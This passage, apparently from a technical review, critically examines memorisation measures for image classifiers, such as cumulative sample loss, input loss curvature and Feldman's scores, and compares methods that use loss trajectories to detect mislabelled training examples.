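The offset ξ turns out to matter a great deal. The appendix defines it as the same sum of losses, shifted by one step. CSL adds up the losses from step 0 to the second-to-last set of weights, and ξ adds up the losses from step 1 to the last. Subtracting one from the other cancels everything in between:

E[CSL] − ξ = E[first loss] − E[last loss]

The bound no longer contains the cumulative loss, only the fall in loss from the start of training to the end. In the invented illustration above, the typical example had a cumulative loss of 3.31 and the mislabelled example had 18.45, but their losses fell by similar amounts, 2.29 and 2.25. The bound is therefore slightly lower for the mislabelled example.

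With cross-entropy, the bound is also too high to be useful. An untrained network on CIFAR-100 has a loss of about ln 100 = 4.6, and the loss on a fitted image ends near zero, so the theorem limits the average memorisation score of any well-fitted group to about 4.6 + β. For ImageNet, the limit is about 6.9 + β.

To compare groups of examples, Ravikumar and colleagues replace ξ with ξ′, the smallest offset of any group. The inequality still holds and CSL no longer cancels, but the bound becomes extremely loose. The theorem sums loss over training steps, and their CIFAR runs had 78,200 steps (200 epochs of 391). If one group's average loss per step is 0.0001 higher than another's, its bound is therefore 7.8 higher.

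The stability assumption causes a different problem. It implies that removing an example from training changes the loss on that example by at most β. For cross-entropy, the proof also relies on an earlier result that this change is at least as large as the example's memorisation score. Together, these imply that no example has a score above β, whatever its trajectory. If the network fully memorises even one image, β must be about 1 or more, and the bound is again above 1.

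The version without β replaces stability with an assumption about generalisation. It requires that networks trained without the examples have, on average, no higher loss on them than an untrained network. This is reasonable for ordinary images but usually false for mislabelled ones, which are the examples a network most clearly memorises. In the ten-class case with 20% false labels described earlier, a network that had learned only the shared patterns would have a loss of about 3.81 on a false label, compared with 2.303 before training.

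The proof also has two weak steps. First, convergence gives an upper limit on the average gradient, which shows that an example is learned by a certain step. A bound on memorisation requires a step before which the example is not learned, and the proof obtains one by treating the upper limit as an equality. Second, the proof assumes that training steps follow, on average, the gradient of the loss in question. This is true of the loss on the whole training set but not of the loss on a chosen group, such as the images with false labels, whose losses often rise early in training. Applying the theorems to groups, as Ravikumar and colleagues do, therefore needs more justification. The theorems do not apply to single examples, since they concern averages.

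Ravikumar and colleagues tested the predicted relationships with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They sorted the images into bins, for instance by learning time, and plotted each bin's average. The averages fell close to a straight line for each pairing of CSL, learning time and memorisation score, from which they inferred that the bounds are probably tight. But bin averages can lie on a straight line even when individual images scatter widely around it. A tight bound would also have to be close in value to the memorisation score, not just rise with it.

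### Comparison with the published scores

The direct comparison is more informative and does not depend on the theorems. Ravikumar and colleagues trained an Inception network on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same architectures Feldman and Zhang used. They then compared several low-compute measures with the memorisation scores Feldman and Zhang had published. The table gives the cosine similarity followed by the Pearson correlation.

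| Measure | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.24, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.06 | 0.64, 0.50 | 0.78, 0.12 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.76, 0.59 | 0.96, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.04 | 0.68, 0.15 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.97, 0.39 | 0.49, 0.17 | 0.79, 0.04 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.69, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.16 | 0.62, 0.33 | 0.84, 0.05 |
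| Cumulative loss (CSL) | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.93, 0.40 | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.94, 0.21 |

CSL has the highest correlation in every column, though Arpit and colleagues' loss sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to the input, comes close on CIFAR-100. Squaring CSL's correlations gives the share of the variation in memorisation that a straight-line fit on CSL accounts for: 62% on CIFAR-100, 41% on ImageNet and 4% among the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images. CSL can therefore separate memorised images from typical ones reasonably well, but it is very little help in ranking the most memorised images.

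Some of that drop is unavoidable because the 50,000 images, about 4% of ImageNet, were chosen for their high scores, and correlations usually shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Errors in the published scores also make up a larger share of the remaining variation. Even so, if CSL is used to pick out the few most memorised images, the list is likely to differ from the one retraining would give.

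The agreement over whole datasets is not surprising, because Feldman's score and CSL both depend largely on how well the other images predict an image's label. Training on images that support the label lowers the loss on this image early, which reduces its CSL. The two measures should disagree when a network fails to fit an image, because its cumulative loss is then high but its memorisation score is close to zero.

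Do and colleagues cite some independent support from Zhao and Triantafillou, who found a strong rank correlation between Feldman's score and measures averaged over training, such as the label's probability. Rank correlation compares only the order of the examples, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it. This makes it a better test for a score that people use mainly for ranking.

The agreement also varies between networks. In an appendix to the CSL paper, the cosine similarity on all of CIFAR-100 is 0.61 for VGG16, 0.73 for MobileNetV2 and 0.70 for Inception. The main table gives 0.87 for Inception, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both CSL and the memorisation score were higher for images where a small change to the pixels was enough to flip the network's prediction. Ravikumar and colleagues also write that CSL reproduces the two-peaked distribution of memorisation scores,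 but the histograms they refer to show learning times.

### Why the cosine similarities are so high

The correlation for the most memorised ImageNet images is 0.21, yet the cosine similarity is 0.94. Cosine similarity treats the two lists of scores as vectors and measures the angle between them:

cosine = (a(1)b(1) + … + a(n)b(n)) / (|a| · |b|)

Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. Without that subtraction, two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction simply because they are positive. If v(a) and v(b) are each list's standard deviation divided by its mean, and r is the correlation, then

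cosine = (1 + r · v(a) · v(b)) / √[(1 + v(a)²) · (1 + v(b)²)]

Suppose the standard deviation of each score is 29% of its mean. The cosine is then 0.94 with r = 0.21, as in the ImageNet result, and would still be 0.92 with r = 0. Highly memorised images all have similar memorisation scores, so almost any measure that varies little across them will have a high cosine with those scores. The appendix reports a cosine of 1.00 for VGG16 on the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, but this does not mean that CSL ranked them correctly.

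In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) regard cosines of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet as a close match because the vectors have 50,000 and over a million entries. Random vectors that long are almost perpendicular if their entries are equally likely to be positive or negative, but memorisation scores are almost never negative. Two random vectors of the same length, with entries drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75. Garg and colleagues do acknowledge that a high cosine over a dataset does not establish a correlation for individual images.

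Cosine similarity can also make a measure look worse than it is. The average memorisation score on CIFAR-100 is about 0.28, so a measure that gave every image the same value would have a cosine of at least 0.53. Final loss has a cosine of only 0.24, even though it correlates slightly with memorisation, probably because a few images with very large final losses dominate its vector. The difference between 0.24 and 0.87 therefore partly reflects the shapes of the two distributions, and the correlations of 0.17 and 0.79 are the fairer comparison.

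### Input loss curvature

Garg and colleagues measure how sharply the loss curves around each training image. They reason that the loss should change quickly around images that conflict with the rest of the data or have few others like them. For example, to fit a frog labelled "truck", the network needs a low loss on that image, while very similar images with the same label would have a high loss.

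The bending is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of input values. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so its Hessian has more than nine million entries. Garg and colleagues avoid computing it. They draw a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1, and use the fact that the average of |Hv|² over such vectors equals the sum of H's squared eigenvalues. They estimate Hv from two ordinary gradients:

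Hv ≈ [gradient at (x + hv) − gradient at x] / h

where h is a small number. They average |Hv|² over several random vectors and then over the epochs of training.

The averaging over epochs has a simple rationale. With two classes, let p be the probability of the label and m the margin. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is −(1 − p) times the gradient of m, and the Hessian is

H = p(1 − p) · ∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p) · ∇²m

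where ∇m and ∇²m are the first and second derivatives of the margin with respect to the image. Both terms approach zero as p approaches 1, provided the margin's own derivatives do not grow too fast. At the end of training, an image that the network has fitted very confidently may therefore have little curvature, whether or not the network memorised it. An earlier method, which measured curvature only after training and in a single direction, had a cosine of 0.17 with the CIFAR-100 scores, compared with 0.82 for the new one. Garg and colleagues changed both the direction and the timing, so this comparison does not show how much the averaging contributed by itself.

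The factor 1 − p also explains why curvature and cumulative loss overlap. Averaged over training, both depend on how long an image stays poorly fitted. Curvature adds information about how sensitive the margin is to the pixels, but this did not improve the agreement with Feldman's score in Ravikumar and colleagues' comparison. Their cosines for curvature, 0.69 and 0.62, are lower than the 0.82 and 0.72 that Garg and colleagues found, possibly because Garg and colleagues used a ResNet-18.

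Garg and colleagues also found a kind of image that the published memorisation scores seem to miss. When they trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels, such as the same photograph labelled "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 images did too. They suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks had not trained long enough to memorise these images, and that duplicates make the scores less reliable.

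Feldman and Zhang's sampling would produce this result even with longer training. About 70% of the networks that trained on the "girl" copy also trained on the "baby" copy. If the pictures are identical, such a network cannot fit both labels, so it predicts "girl" perhaps half the time. The other 30% can predict "girl" every time. The image's score therefore cannot be much above 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, which is too low to rank among the 100 most memorised images. The low score follows partly from Feldman's definition, under which a network that cannot fit a label has not memorised it. Curvature and cumulative loss will both be high for such images, since the loss on at least one of the copies never approaches zero.

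A result from image generators suggests that curvature might measure memorisation more reliably for whole models than for single images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature over the training images tracks how far a diffusion model has memorised its data, but cannot predict how often the model will copy a particular image. However, copied images did have higher curvature than others when memorisation began.

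### Adding up gradients, and stopping early

In 2026, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, who had earlier proposed CSL, introduced a related measure in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*. The cumulative sample gradient (CSG) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, accumulated over training. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients, can also supply these input gradients with almost no extra computation.

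In the two-class case, the length of the input gradient is (1 − p) · |∇m|. Like CSL, CSG is therefore large for an image that stays poorly fitted for a long time. It is larger still if small changes to the pixels would shift the image's margin. The CSL theorems give an upper bound on memorisation in terms of cumulative loss, while the CSG theorems give an upper bound on the gradient sum in terms of memorisation and learning time. A high CSG would then be evidence of memorisation, whereas the CSL bound could at best show that a low CSL rules it out.

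The average input gradient rises during training, peaks and then declines, and the overall size of the weights (the weight norm) peaks at about the same time. The inequality for the first layer gives one reason to expect a connection, since larger weights allow larger input gradients. Ravikumar and colleagues used this to devise a rule for stopping training when the weight norm peaks. The rule needs no held-out data, because the weight norm depends only on the network.

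The rule requires the weight norm to peak. Without weight decay, the norm may never peak, as in the 4,000-epoch run by Soudry and colleagues.

| Measure | Approximate cost, in ordinary training runs |
|---|---|
| Feldman and Zhang's scores | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Input loss curvature | 4 to 14, depending on the number of random vectors |
| Cumulative loss (CSL) | 1 |
| Cumulative sample gradient (CSG), with early stopping | 0.1 |

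The first three figures come from the CSL paper, which counts a forward pass as one unit of work and a backward pass as two. The last follows from the reported tenfold reduction in computation relative to CSL. Nearly all of that reduction must come from stopping early, because CSL already needs no more computation than training. Adding up losses over the same shortened run would take just as little.

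Ravikumar and colleagues report that CSG already aligns closely with Feldman's score a tenth of the way through training, when a network may not yet have fitted many of its hardest images. If so, CSG is mostly predicting memorisation from an image's difficulty at that stage. That is enough to rank images, but it doesn't show that the network has memorised them yet.

### Images altered to raise the score

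Some people want to use memorisation scores to price data, because highly memorised examples can contribute a lot to accuracy. Do and colleagues studied whether a seller could inflate the scores by altering images while keeping their labels. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, altered images scored markedly higher than unaltered ones. This was true of Feldman's score, which they estimated from 100 networks at a time, and of three substitutes that need less computation, namely curvature, the label's probability averaged over training, and a risk score based on membership inference. The network's test accuracy did not fall significantly, so a buyer who checked only accuracy might not notice the alterations.

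They also argue that a very accurate classifier will always be open to such manipulation unless its training method limits the influence of any single example. That agrees with what the score measures, because a network has to memorise the label of an image that resembles no other.

The networks did memorise the altered images in Feldman's sense, so the images' scores are not really errors. Memorisation does not measure an image's value, though, since a useful photograph of a rare animal and a useless distorted picture can have equally high scores. The experiment is mildly encouraging about agreement, because changing the images mostly moved Feldman's score and its substitutes in the same direction.

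### A measure of memorisation that disagrees with Feldman's

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, question whether Feldman's score measures memorisation. They give every training image a second, random label that stays fixed throughout training, and add an extra output layer to the network to predict it. Only this layer learns from the random labels. The rest of the network trains on the real classes, so the extra layer can predict the random labels only if the network's features contain enough detail to tell individual images apart.

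On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of them correctly. It could not fit the random labels when attached to an untrained network, so the network must have acquired the identifying detail during ordinary training. The layer's accuracy began to rise slightly before training and test accuracy moved apart, at around epoch 20.

For CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues averaged each image's random-label accuracy over 50 runs and compared it with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The correlation was 0.08, which is statistically distinguishable from zero with so many images but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Noise does not explain the weak correlation, because independent estimates of an image's random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9. Feldman and Zhang's scores also cluster around two values, while random-label accuracy roughly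 follows a bell curve.

Becker and colleagues conclude that Feldman's score measures generalisation. They argue that leaving out one image and testing the network on it is like using a validation set of one image, so the score shows how unusual that image is within its dataset. They also point out that near-duplicates get low scores even though a network may have memorised them.

This fairly describes why Feldman's score differs between images, but the score also requires that networks trained on the image predict its label. An image that no network ever fits generalises badly but still scores zero. Feldman's score measures whether a network's prediction of an image's label depends on having trained on that image, whereas random-label accuracy measures whether the network's features identify the image. A network's features can distinguish a typical frog from every other frog, even though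 the network would have called it a frog without training on it.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with 10% false labels, adding a penalty that discouraged it from keeping features that reveal the random labels. The network then fitted fewer of the false labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. False labels are the clearest case of high memorisation scores. A network seems to need identifying detail to memorise a label, but it also seems to keep such detail for many images whose labels it doesn't need to memorise. That would explain why the two measures are closely connected across whole networks but hardly at all across images.

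The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each dataset covers its classes. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, a network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images, which supports Feldman's argument that rare cases require memorisation. Duplicates between the CIFAR-100 training and test sets also contributed to the drop in accuracy, because a network that memorises the training copy classifies the test copy correctly.

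These figures do not determine how well cumulative loss would agree with random-label accuracy. Even if all the correlations came from the same networks, a correlation of 0.79 between CSL and Feldman's score and one of 0.08 between Feldman's score and random-label accuracy would allow anything from about −0.55 to 0.67 between CSL and random-label accuracy. The existing comparisons support only the narrower conclusion that a high cumulative loss usually means the rest of the training data gives little support to an image's label. A high loss does not show how much detail about the image the network has kept.

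## Can loss trajectories find mislabelled examples?

Loss trajectories are very good at finding randomly replaced labels. When up to 10% of labels have been replaced this way, cumulative loss ranks false labels above correct ones about 99% of the time. Loss trajectories work less well when the errors follow a pattern, as human errors often do, and high loss alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a rare image. This second problem matters most when someone wants to delete high-loss examples automatically.

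### Keeping the examples with low loss

Most methods start from the observation that networks usually fit false labels late. Early in training, then, a low loss suggests a correct label.

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses loss to select training examples within each batch. It trains two networks at once. Each network ranks the examples in a batch by loss and passes those with the lowest losses to the other network, which trains only on them. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls over the first epochs to roughly one minus the noise rate, which the user has to estimate. With 20% false labels and a batch of 128, each network ends up training on about 102 examples. A single network choosing its own examples would tend to reinforce its mistakes, because once it has fitted a false label, that example has a low loss and keeps being selected. Two networks that start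 from different weights make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the false labels the other has fitted.

Arazo and colleagues (2019) estimated it from the losses instead. If training has reached the stage where the network knows the classes but few individual labels, a histogram of the losses has one heap near zero and another at high values. They fitted two overlapping distributions to it, one for correct labels (c) and one for false ones (f). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example with loss L has a false label is

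P(false | L) = π(f) q(L | f) / [π(c) q(L | c) + π(f) q(L | f)]

where π(c) and π(f) are the shares of the two groups and q is the density of losses within each. The fit alternates between computing this probability for every example and re-estimating the shares and densities with those probabilities as weights. Arazo and colleagues used beta distributions, which can be lopsided, as losses near zero are. DivideMix, by Li and colleagues (2020), used two Gaussians. It then kept the suspected images but ignored their labels, treating them as unlabelled data.

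Suppose 20% of the labels are false and the losses are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for correct labels, and a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for false ones. An example with a loss of 1.2 then has a 32% probability of being mislabelled, and one with a loss of 1.5 has a 97% probability. An example's loss ordinarily varies by more than this 0.3 difference between epochs, so the same example could be classed as correctly labelled at one epoch and mislabelled at the next.

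Both methods use the loss at a single point in training, so they depend on choosing that point well. After the network has memorised the false labels, the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples merge into one group. A two-component mixture model also splits any set of losses into two groups, even when every label is correct.

### Deliberately mislabelled examples as a yardstick

AUM averages the margin over many epochs, which removes much of the noise. It still needs a cut-off, and a suitable one differs between datasets. Pleiss and colleagues found the cut-off by planting examples whose labels were certain to be wrong:

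1. From N training examples in c classes, pick N/(c + 1) at random and move them to a new class that does not exist. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 4,090.
2. Train a network with one extra output until the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, recording every example's margin.
3. Find the AUM that 99% of the planted examples fall below.
4. Flag every other example at or below that value.
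5. Repeat with a different planted set, to judge the examples that served as plants the first time.

The two shortened runs together need about as much computation as one normal run. The new class guarantees that every planted label is wrong. Moving images to random existing classes would have accidentally given some already mislabelled images their true label.

Pleiss and colleagues then removed the flagged examples and trained a 32-layer residual network on the rest. The table shows its test error in percent, along with the errors from their runs of the two earlier methods. In the loss-mixture row, the network also trained on a blend of given and predicted labels, so its error does not depend on detection alone.

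| Training method | CIFAR-10, 20% false | 40% | 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% false | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 25.0 | 43.3 | 83.4 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 91.8 |
| Co-teaching | 11.2 | 13.5 | 80.7 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 89.1 |
| Loss mixture (Arazo and colleagues) | 20.6 | 31.2 | diverged | 47.0 | 57.0 | 87.2 |
| AUM with planted examples | 9.8 | 12.5 | 45.6 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 68.3 |
| Correct labels only | 9.0 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 39.0 | 55.1 |

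At 20% and 40% noise, co-teaching came within about two points of AUM, though it was given the noise rate. On CIFAR-100, AUM did slightly better than training on exactly the correctly labelled images. Pleiss and colleagues suggest this is because AUM also removed images that were ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. Precision and recall were lowest on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, when few labels were false, as is the case in most datasets labelled with reasonable care.

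### Forgetting, matching and learned detectors

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), Maini and colleagues train a network on one half of the data until it fits every label, then continue training on the other half only. They record how soon the network stops predicting the given label for each example in the first half. This should happen quickly for a frog labelled "truck", because the second half contains many frogs labelled "frog", which push the prediction back towards the true class. It should happen more slowly for a correctly labelled orange frog, because little in the second half contradicts its label.

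They proved this order for a linear classifier with an exponential loss. The first half contains one mislabelled example, one rare example and one that is complex, meaning hard for other reasons. If training on the second half continues forever, the classifier forgets the mislabelled example and, much more slowly, the rare one, but never the complex one. The proof assumes that the second half has no mislabelled or rare examples of its own, which is unlikely to be true of a dataset that someone is searching for label errors.

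Siddiqui and colleagues (2022) returned to a single training run but used the whole loss trajectory. They built small probe sets of known types, such as typical images, atypical images and images with random labels, and recorded their losses alongside those of the other training examples. They then gave each remaining example the most common type among the probe trajectories closest to its own. Comparing whole trajectories, rather than applying a cut-off to one number, allows the method to distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. However, users must first find atypical images for the probe set, and the method can only separate types whose trajectories differ.

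The LSTM of Jia and colleagues, described earlier, also learns the comparison. Researchers usually plant the known label errors in its training data, and if those errors are random, the detector learns to recognise random errors.

### Cumulative loss on random errors

Ravikumar and colleagues compared the cumulative sample loss with several of these methods. They planted random false labels, as described earlier, and trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs. In a separate test, they inserted 250 duplicates. The table gives the AUROCs.

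| Score | CIFAR-10, 1% false | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 10% | Duplicates, CIFAR-10 | Duplicates, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First epoch with a correct prediction | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| One minus the label's probability | 0.878 | 0.653 | 0.726 | 0.688 | 0.924 | 0.862 |
| Confident learning | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.854 | 0.553 | 0.587 |
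| Second-split forgetting | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.794 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.964 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.989 |

Confident learning checks each label against networks that did not train on that example, which takes three training runs here. Second-split forgetting roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Both halves of the data contained false labels, contrary to the theorem's assumption. Curvature comes very close to cumulative loss on CIFAR-100 but needs much more computation. The comparison leaves out AUM, forgetting counts and the mean loss over early epochs, so it does not show that cumulative loss is better than other simple averages.

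Even with an AUROC near 0.99, a person checking the ranked list can have to look through many correct labels to find the false ones. With 1% noise, CIFAR-10 has 500 false labels and 49,500 presumed correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.985, about 770 of the correct labels rank above a false label on average. With 10% noise, the AUROC is nearly the same and the average is about 590, but there are 5,000 false labels to find. A few badly ranked false labels may account for much of these averages, so the top of the list could be cleaner than they suggest. Some of the "correct" labels at the top are also real mistakes in the original datasets, which lowers the measured AUROC.

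The AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.989 for inserted duplicates are hard to explain unless the copies had conflicting labels. A copy with the same label as the original should lower the cumulative loss, because the network trains on the picture twice per epoch and fits it sooner, whereas conflicting labels raise it. Ravikumar and colleagues found many pairs with conflicting labels among the 32 images with the highest cumulative loss in unmodified CIFAR-100, including the same photograph labelled "crab" and "spider". If the inserted duplicates also had conflicting labels, the experiment was a second test for wrong labels, and ranking images by cumulative loss would miss duplicates with matching labels.

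### Why does the first correct epoch score 0.5?

The first row of the table shows that the first epoch with a correct prediction did no better than guessing at detecting mislabelled examples on CIFAR-10. This is the oddest result in the table, because the measure should be a decent detector if networks fit false labels late. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the result to noise, since a network may get an example right in one epoch and wrong in the next.

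Noise alone seems too weak to explain the AUROC of 0.495 on CIFAR-10. In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes with 20% false labels, the network matched at least 98% of the correct labels at epoch 5 and at most 3% of the false ones. Even if a different 3% had matched in each of the first five epochs, 85% of the false labels would not yet have matched. Ranking by first match would then have an AUROC of at least 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.83. CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, but 0.495 is far below 0.83. The same score also reached 0.703 and 0.742 on the duplicates.

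One possible explanation is that predictions were compared with the original labels instead of the false ones. Early in training, a network usually predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, so mislabelled images would count as correct about as early as the rest, and the AUROC would be close to 0.5. The paper's definition, the first epoch at which the network classifies a sample correctly, doesn't specify which labels to use. This explanation is a guess, and rerunning the published code would settle it.

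Later work has used more robust versions of learning time. One version treats an example as learned only after the network has classified it correctly for several epochs in a row, so an isolated lucky guess does not count. The number of wrong predictions, which did well throughout training in the feature comparison mentioned earlier, is also less sensitive to lucky guesses.

### Which epochs to use, and whether to use the label

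The table extends the detection results of Baygorrea and Gomes mentioned earlier, for MNIST with false labels spread evenly over the wrong classes. Some scores use the given label, while others, such as how much the class probabilities vary over time or how often the predicted class changes, use only the network's predictions.

| Score, and number of epochs it covers | 20% false | 40% | 60% | 80% |
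|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, first 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| Mean loss, first 25 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.846 |
| Mean loss, first 50 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.722 |
| Variance of probabilities, first 10 | 0.619 | 0.518 | 0.445 | 0.438 |
| Variance of probabilities, first 50 | 0.969 | 0.936 | 0.875 | 0.589 |
| Changes of predicted class, first 10 | 0.554 | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.572 |
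| Changes of predicted class, first 50 | 0.928 | 0.876 | 0.806 | 0.659 |

Memorisation spoils the ranking by loss, while scores that ignore the given label are of little use until it starts.

Baygorrea and Gomes expected statistical complexity to come within 0.02 of the best established score, but it missed by 0.48 on average in the runs with 20% to 80% false labels. At 80%, its AUROC was 0.401, so it tended to rank correct labels as more suspicious than false ones.

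At 20% noise, the choice of window hardly matters for the loss. The runs by Ravikumar and colleagues had even less noise, and their learning rate stayed high until epoch 120, which probably delayed memorisation. That would explain why summing over all 200 epochs did no harm. Someone who suspects a large share of bad labels should stop summing much earlier.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random label errors are easier to find because they follow no consistent pattern. When mislabelled examples are all given the same wrong label, they form a pattern that the network learns early.

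The idealised network from earlier, which knows the classes and the noise level but no individual labels, shows how much this matters. If a share ρ of the labels is false, its loss on a false label exceeds its loss on a correct one by

ln[9(1 − ρ)/ρ] when the errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes

ln[(1 − ρ)/ρ] when they all go to the same wrong class

The two gaps are 4.39 and 2.20 at 10% noise, and 2.60 and 0.41 at 40%. Ordinary differences between images can easily hide a gap of 0.41, since a slightly blurred, correctly labelled frog may have a higher loss than a sharp, mislabelled one.

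Baygorrea and Gomes trained on errors of the second kind, which they call pair-flip noise. They measured only when the network memorised the false labels and when to stop training, and did not test detection. After correcting for chance matches, they found that the network had memorised half of the false labels by about epoch 17 to 19, compared with 18 to 25 for evenly spread errors. So there is still a period before memorisation, but the losses differ so little during it that detection is difficult.

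Pleiss and colleagues tested detection on such errors by moving labels to the next class in a fixed order. AUM still had high precision and recall at 20% noise, but its recall dropped at 30% and 40%, as did the recall of the loss mixtures. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of these errors, removing the flagged images lowered test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while a network trained on the correct labels reached 10.8%. A method that used a different loss function and no detection step reached 16.0%.

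Their explanation is that the planted examples stop resembling the real errors. In the idealised network with ten real classes, a label from a consistent mistake has a larger margin than a planted label. The difference is ln(10ρ), which is 0.69 at 20% noise, 1.10 at 30% and 1.39 at 40%. For evenly spread errors the difference is ln(10ρ/9), which is negative at all three levels, so these errors have smaller margins than the planted examples, as intended. The cut-off is above the average margin of the planted examples, so it can still catch errors when the difference is small and positive, which may be why the method still worked at 20% noise.

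How much this matters in practice depends on how people make mistakes. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that such systematic errors often reach 40%, and point to their results on real data, which are encouraging for labels taken from the web. On 50 classes of WebVision, whose labels are the search terms that returned each image, AUM flagged 17.8% of the images, and removing them lowered test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On a million clothing photographs labelled in a similar way, test error fell from 33.5% to 29.6%.

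Mistakes in labels taken from web searches are often blatant, but people annotated ImageNet with care. AUM flagged 2.7% of its images, and removing them raised the error from 24.2% to 24.4%. Pleiss and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet has few labelling errors, but the result would be the same if most of the errors were plausible ones that AUM cannot detect. Annotators tend to mislabel images that really do look like the wrong class, and that resemblance keeps the loss on the false label low.

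The relabelling by Swayamdipta and colleagues, described earlier, gives some direct evidence on human-made datasets. Some of the WinoGrande examples that their classifier passed were also wrong or ambiguous, so if most of the dataset passed, the classifier missed many such examples.

In *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*, Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026) imitated two common annotation mistakes in medical videos of 65 preterm infants. Experts had marked 12 joints in 7,563 frames, and the researchers shifted some of the marks slightly or swapped left and right for whole sets of them. They then trained a classifier to identify the joint at each marked position and its side of the body, and recorded the cross-entropy loss for each of these two tasks over 40 epochs. From each loss trajectory they calculated the relative size of the fall and the time from the highest to the lowest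 loss. A clustering algorithm used these measurements to divide the marks into two groups.

For shifted marks, the F1 score stayed between 0.90 and 0.91 as the share of bad marks rose from 10% to 40%. For swapped marks, it fell from 0.894 to 0.699, since at 40% the training data contain nearly as many wrong sides as right ones. A loss trajectory can reveal a mistake only if the mistake affects what the network has to predict. The loss for naming the joint was therefore almost useless for finding swaps, because a left knee marked as a right knee is still labelled a knee. Using only the timing of that loss gave an F1 score of 0.001.

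### What filtering throws away

Cardinale and colleagues turned to classification because their earlier method, which used the loss for locating joints, flagged many correct marks where the joint was blurred or hidden. Hard and wrong marks had similar loss trajectories, which is the main objection to using trajectories to find mislabelled examples. The new method separates them better but does not remove the problem. On COCO, a large and varied collection of everyday photographs, the hardest joints to sort were ankles, which are often hidden or blurred.

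They also tested a detector like this as a filter. They trained a standard pose network on COCO with and without the flagged marks, then measured its average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) on clean data.

| Share of shifted marks | F1 score of the detector | Average precision, all marks | Average precision, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.510 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| 20% | 0.670 | 0.544 | 0.618 |
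| 30% | 0.733 | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.784 | 0.522 | 0.573 |

When few labels were wrong, filtering made the network worse. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so when only a tenth of the labels are wrong, it puts many correctly labelled examples in the mislabelled group. If it found 90% of the wrong labels at that noise level, an F1 score of 0.510 would mean that nearly two-thirds of the examples it discarded were correctly labelled.

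Pleiss and colleagues report the same danger for image classifiers. INCV, a method that filters by cross-validation and then by loss, removed 27.4% of the unmodified CIFAR-100 images, and test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%. AUM removed 13.0%, and the error fell to 31.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, INCV removed 27.6% and the error rose from 49.3% to 56.1%, while AUM removed 19.9% and the error fell to 48.6%. INCV also changes the training procedure, so its filter may not account for all of the added error. Removing CIFAR-100 images at random always raised the error, whereas removing them in order of AUM lowered it up to about the cutoff indicated by the planted examples. The images AUM removes therefore seem, on average, to increase the network's error when they are kept.

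Test accuracy averaged over a whole dataset barely reflects performance on a rare kind of image, so a filter can delete most of the orange frogs and still look successful. Feldman and Zhang found that removing highly memorised ImageNet images lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, which suggests that these small drops in accuracy add up. The methods for distinguishing rare examples from mislabelled ones all need something that an ordinary training run lacks: a second half of the data, a set of known rare examples, or a person who looks at the image. Unless one of these is available, it is safer to use a ranking by loss as a list of examples for someone to check than as a list to delete.

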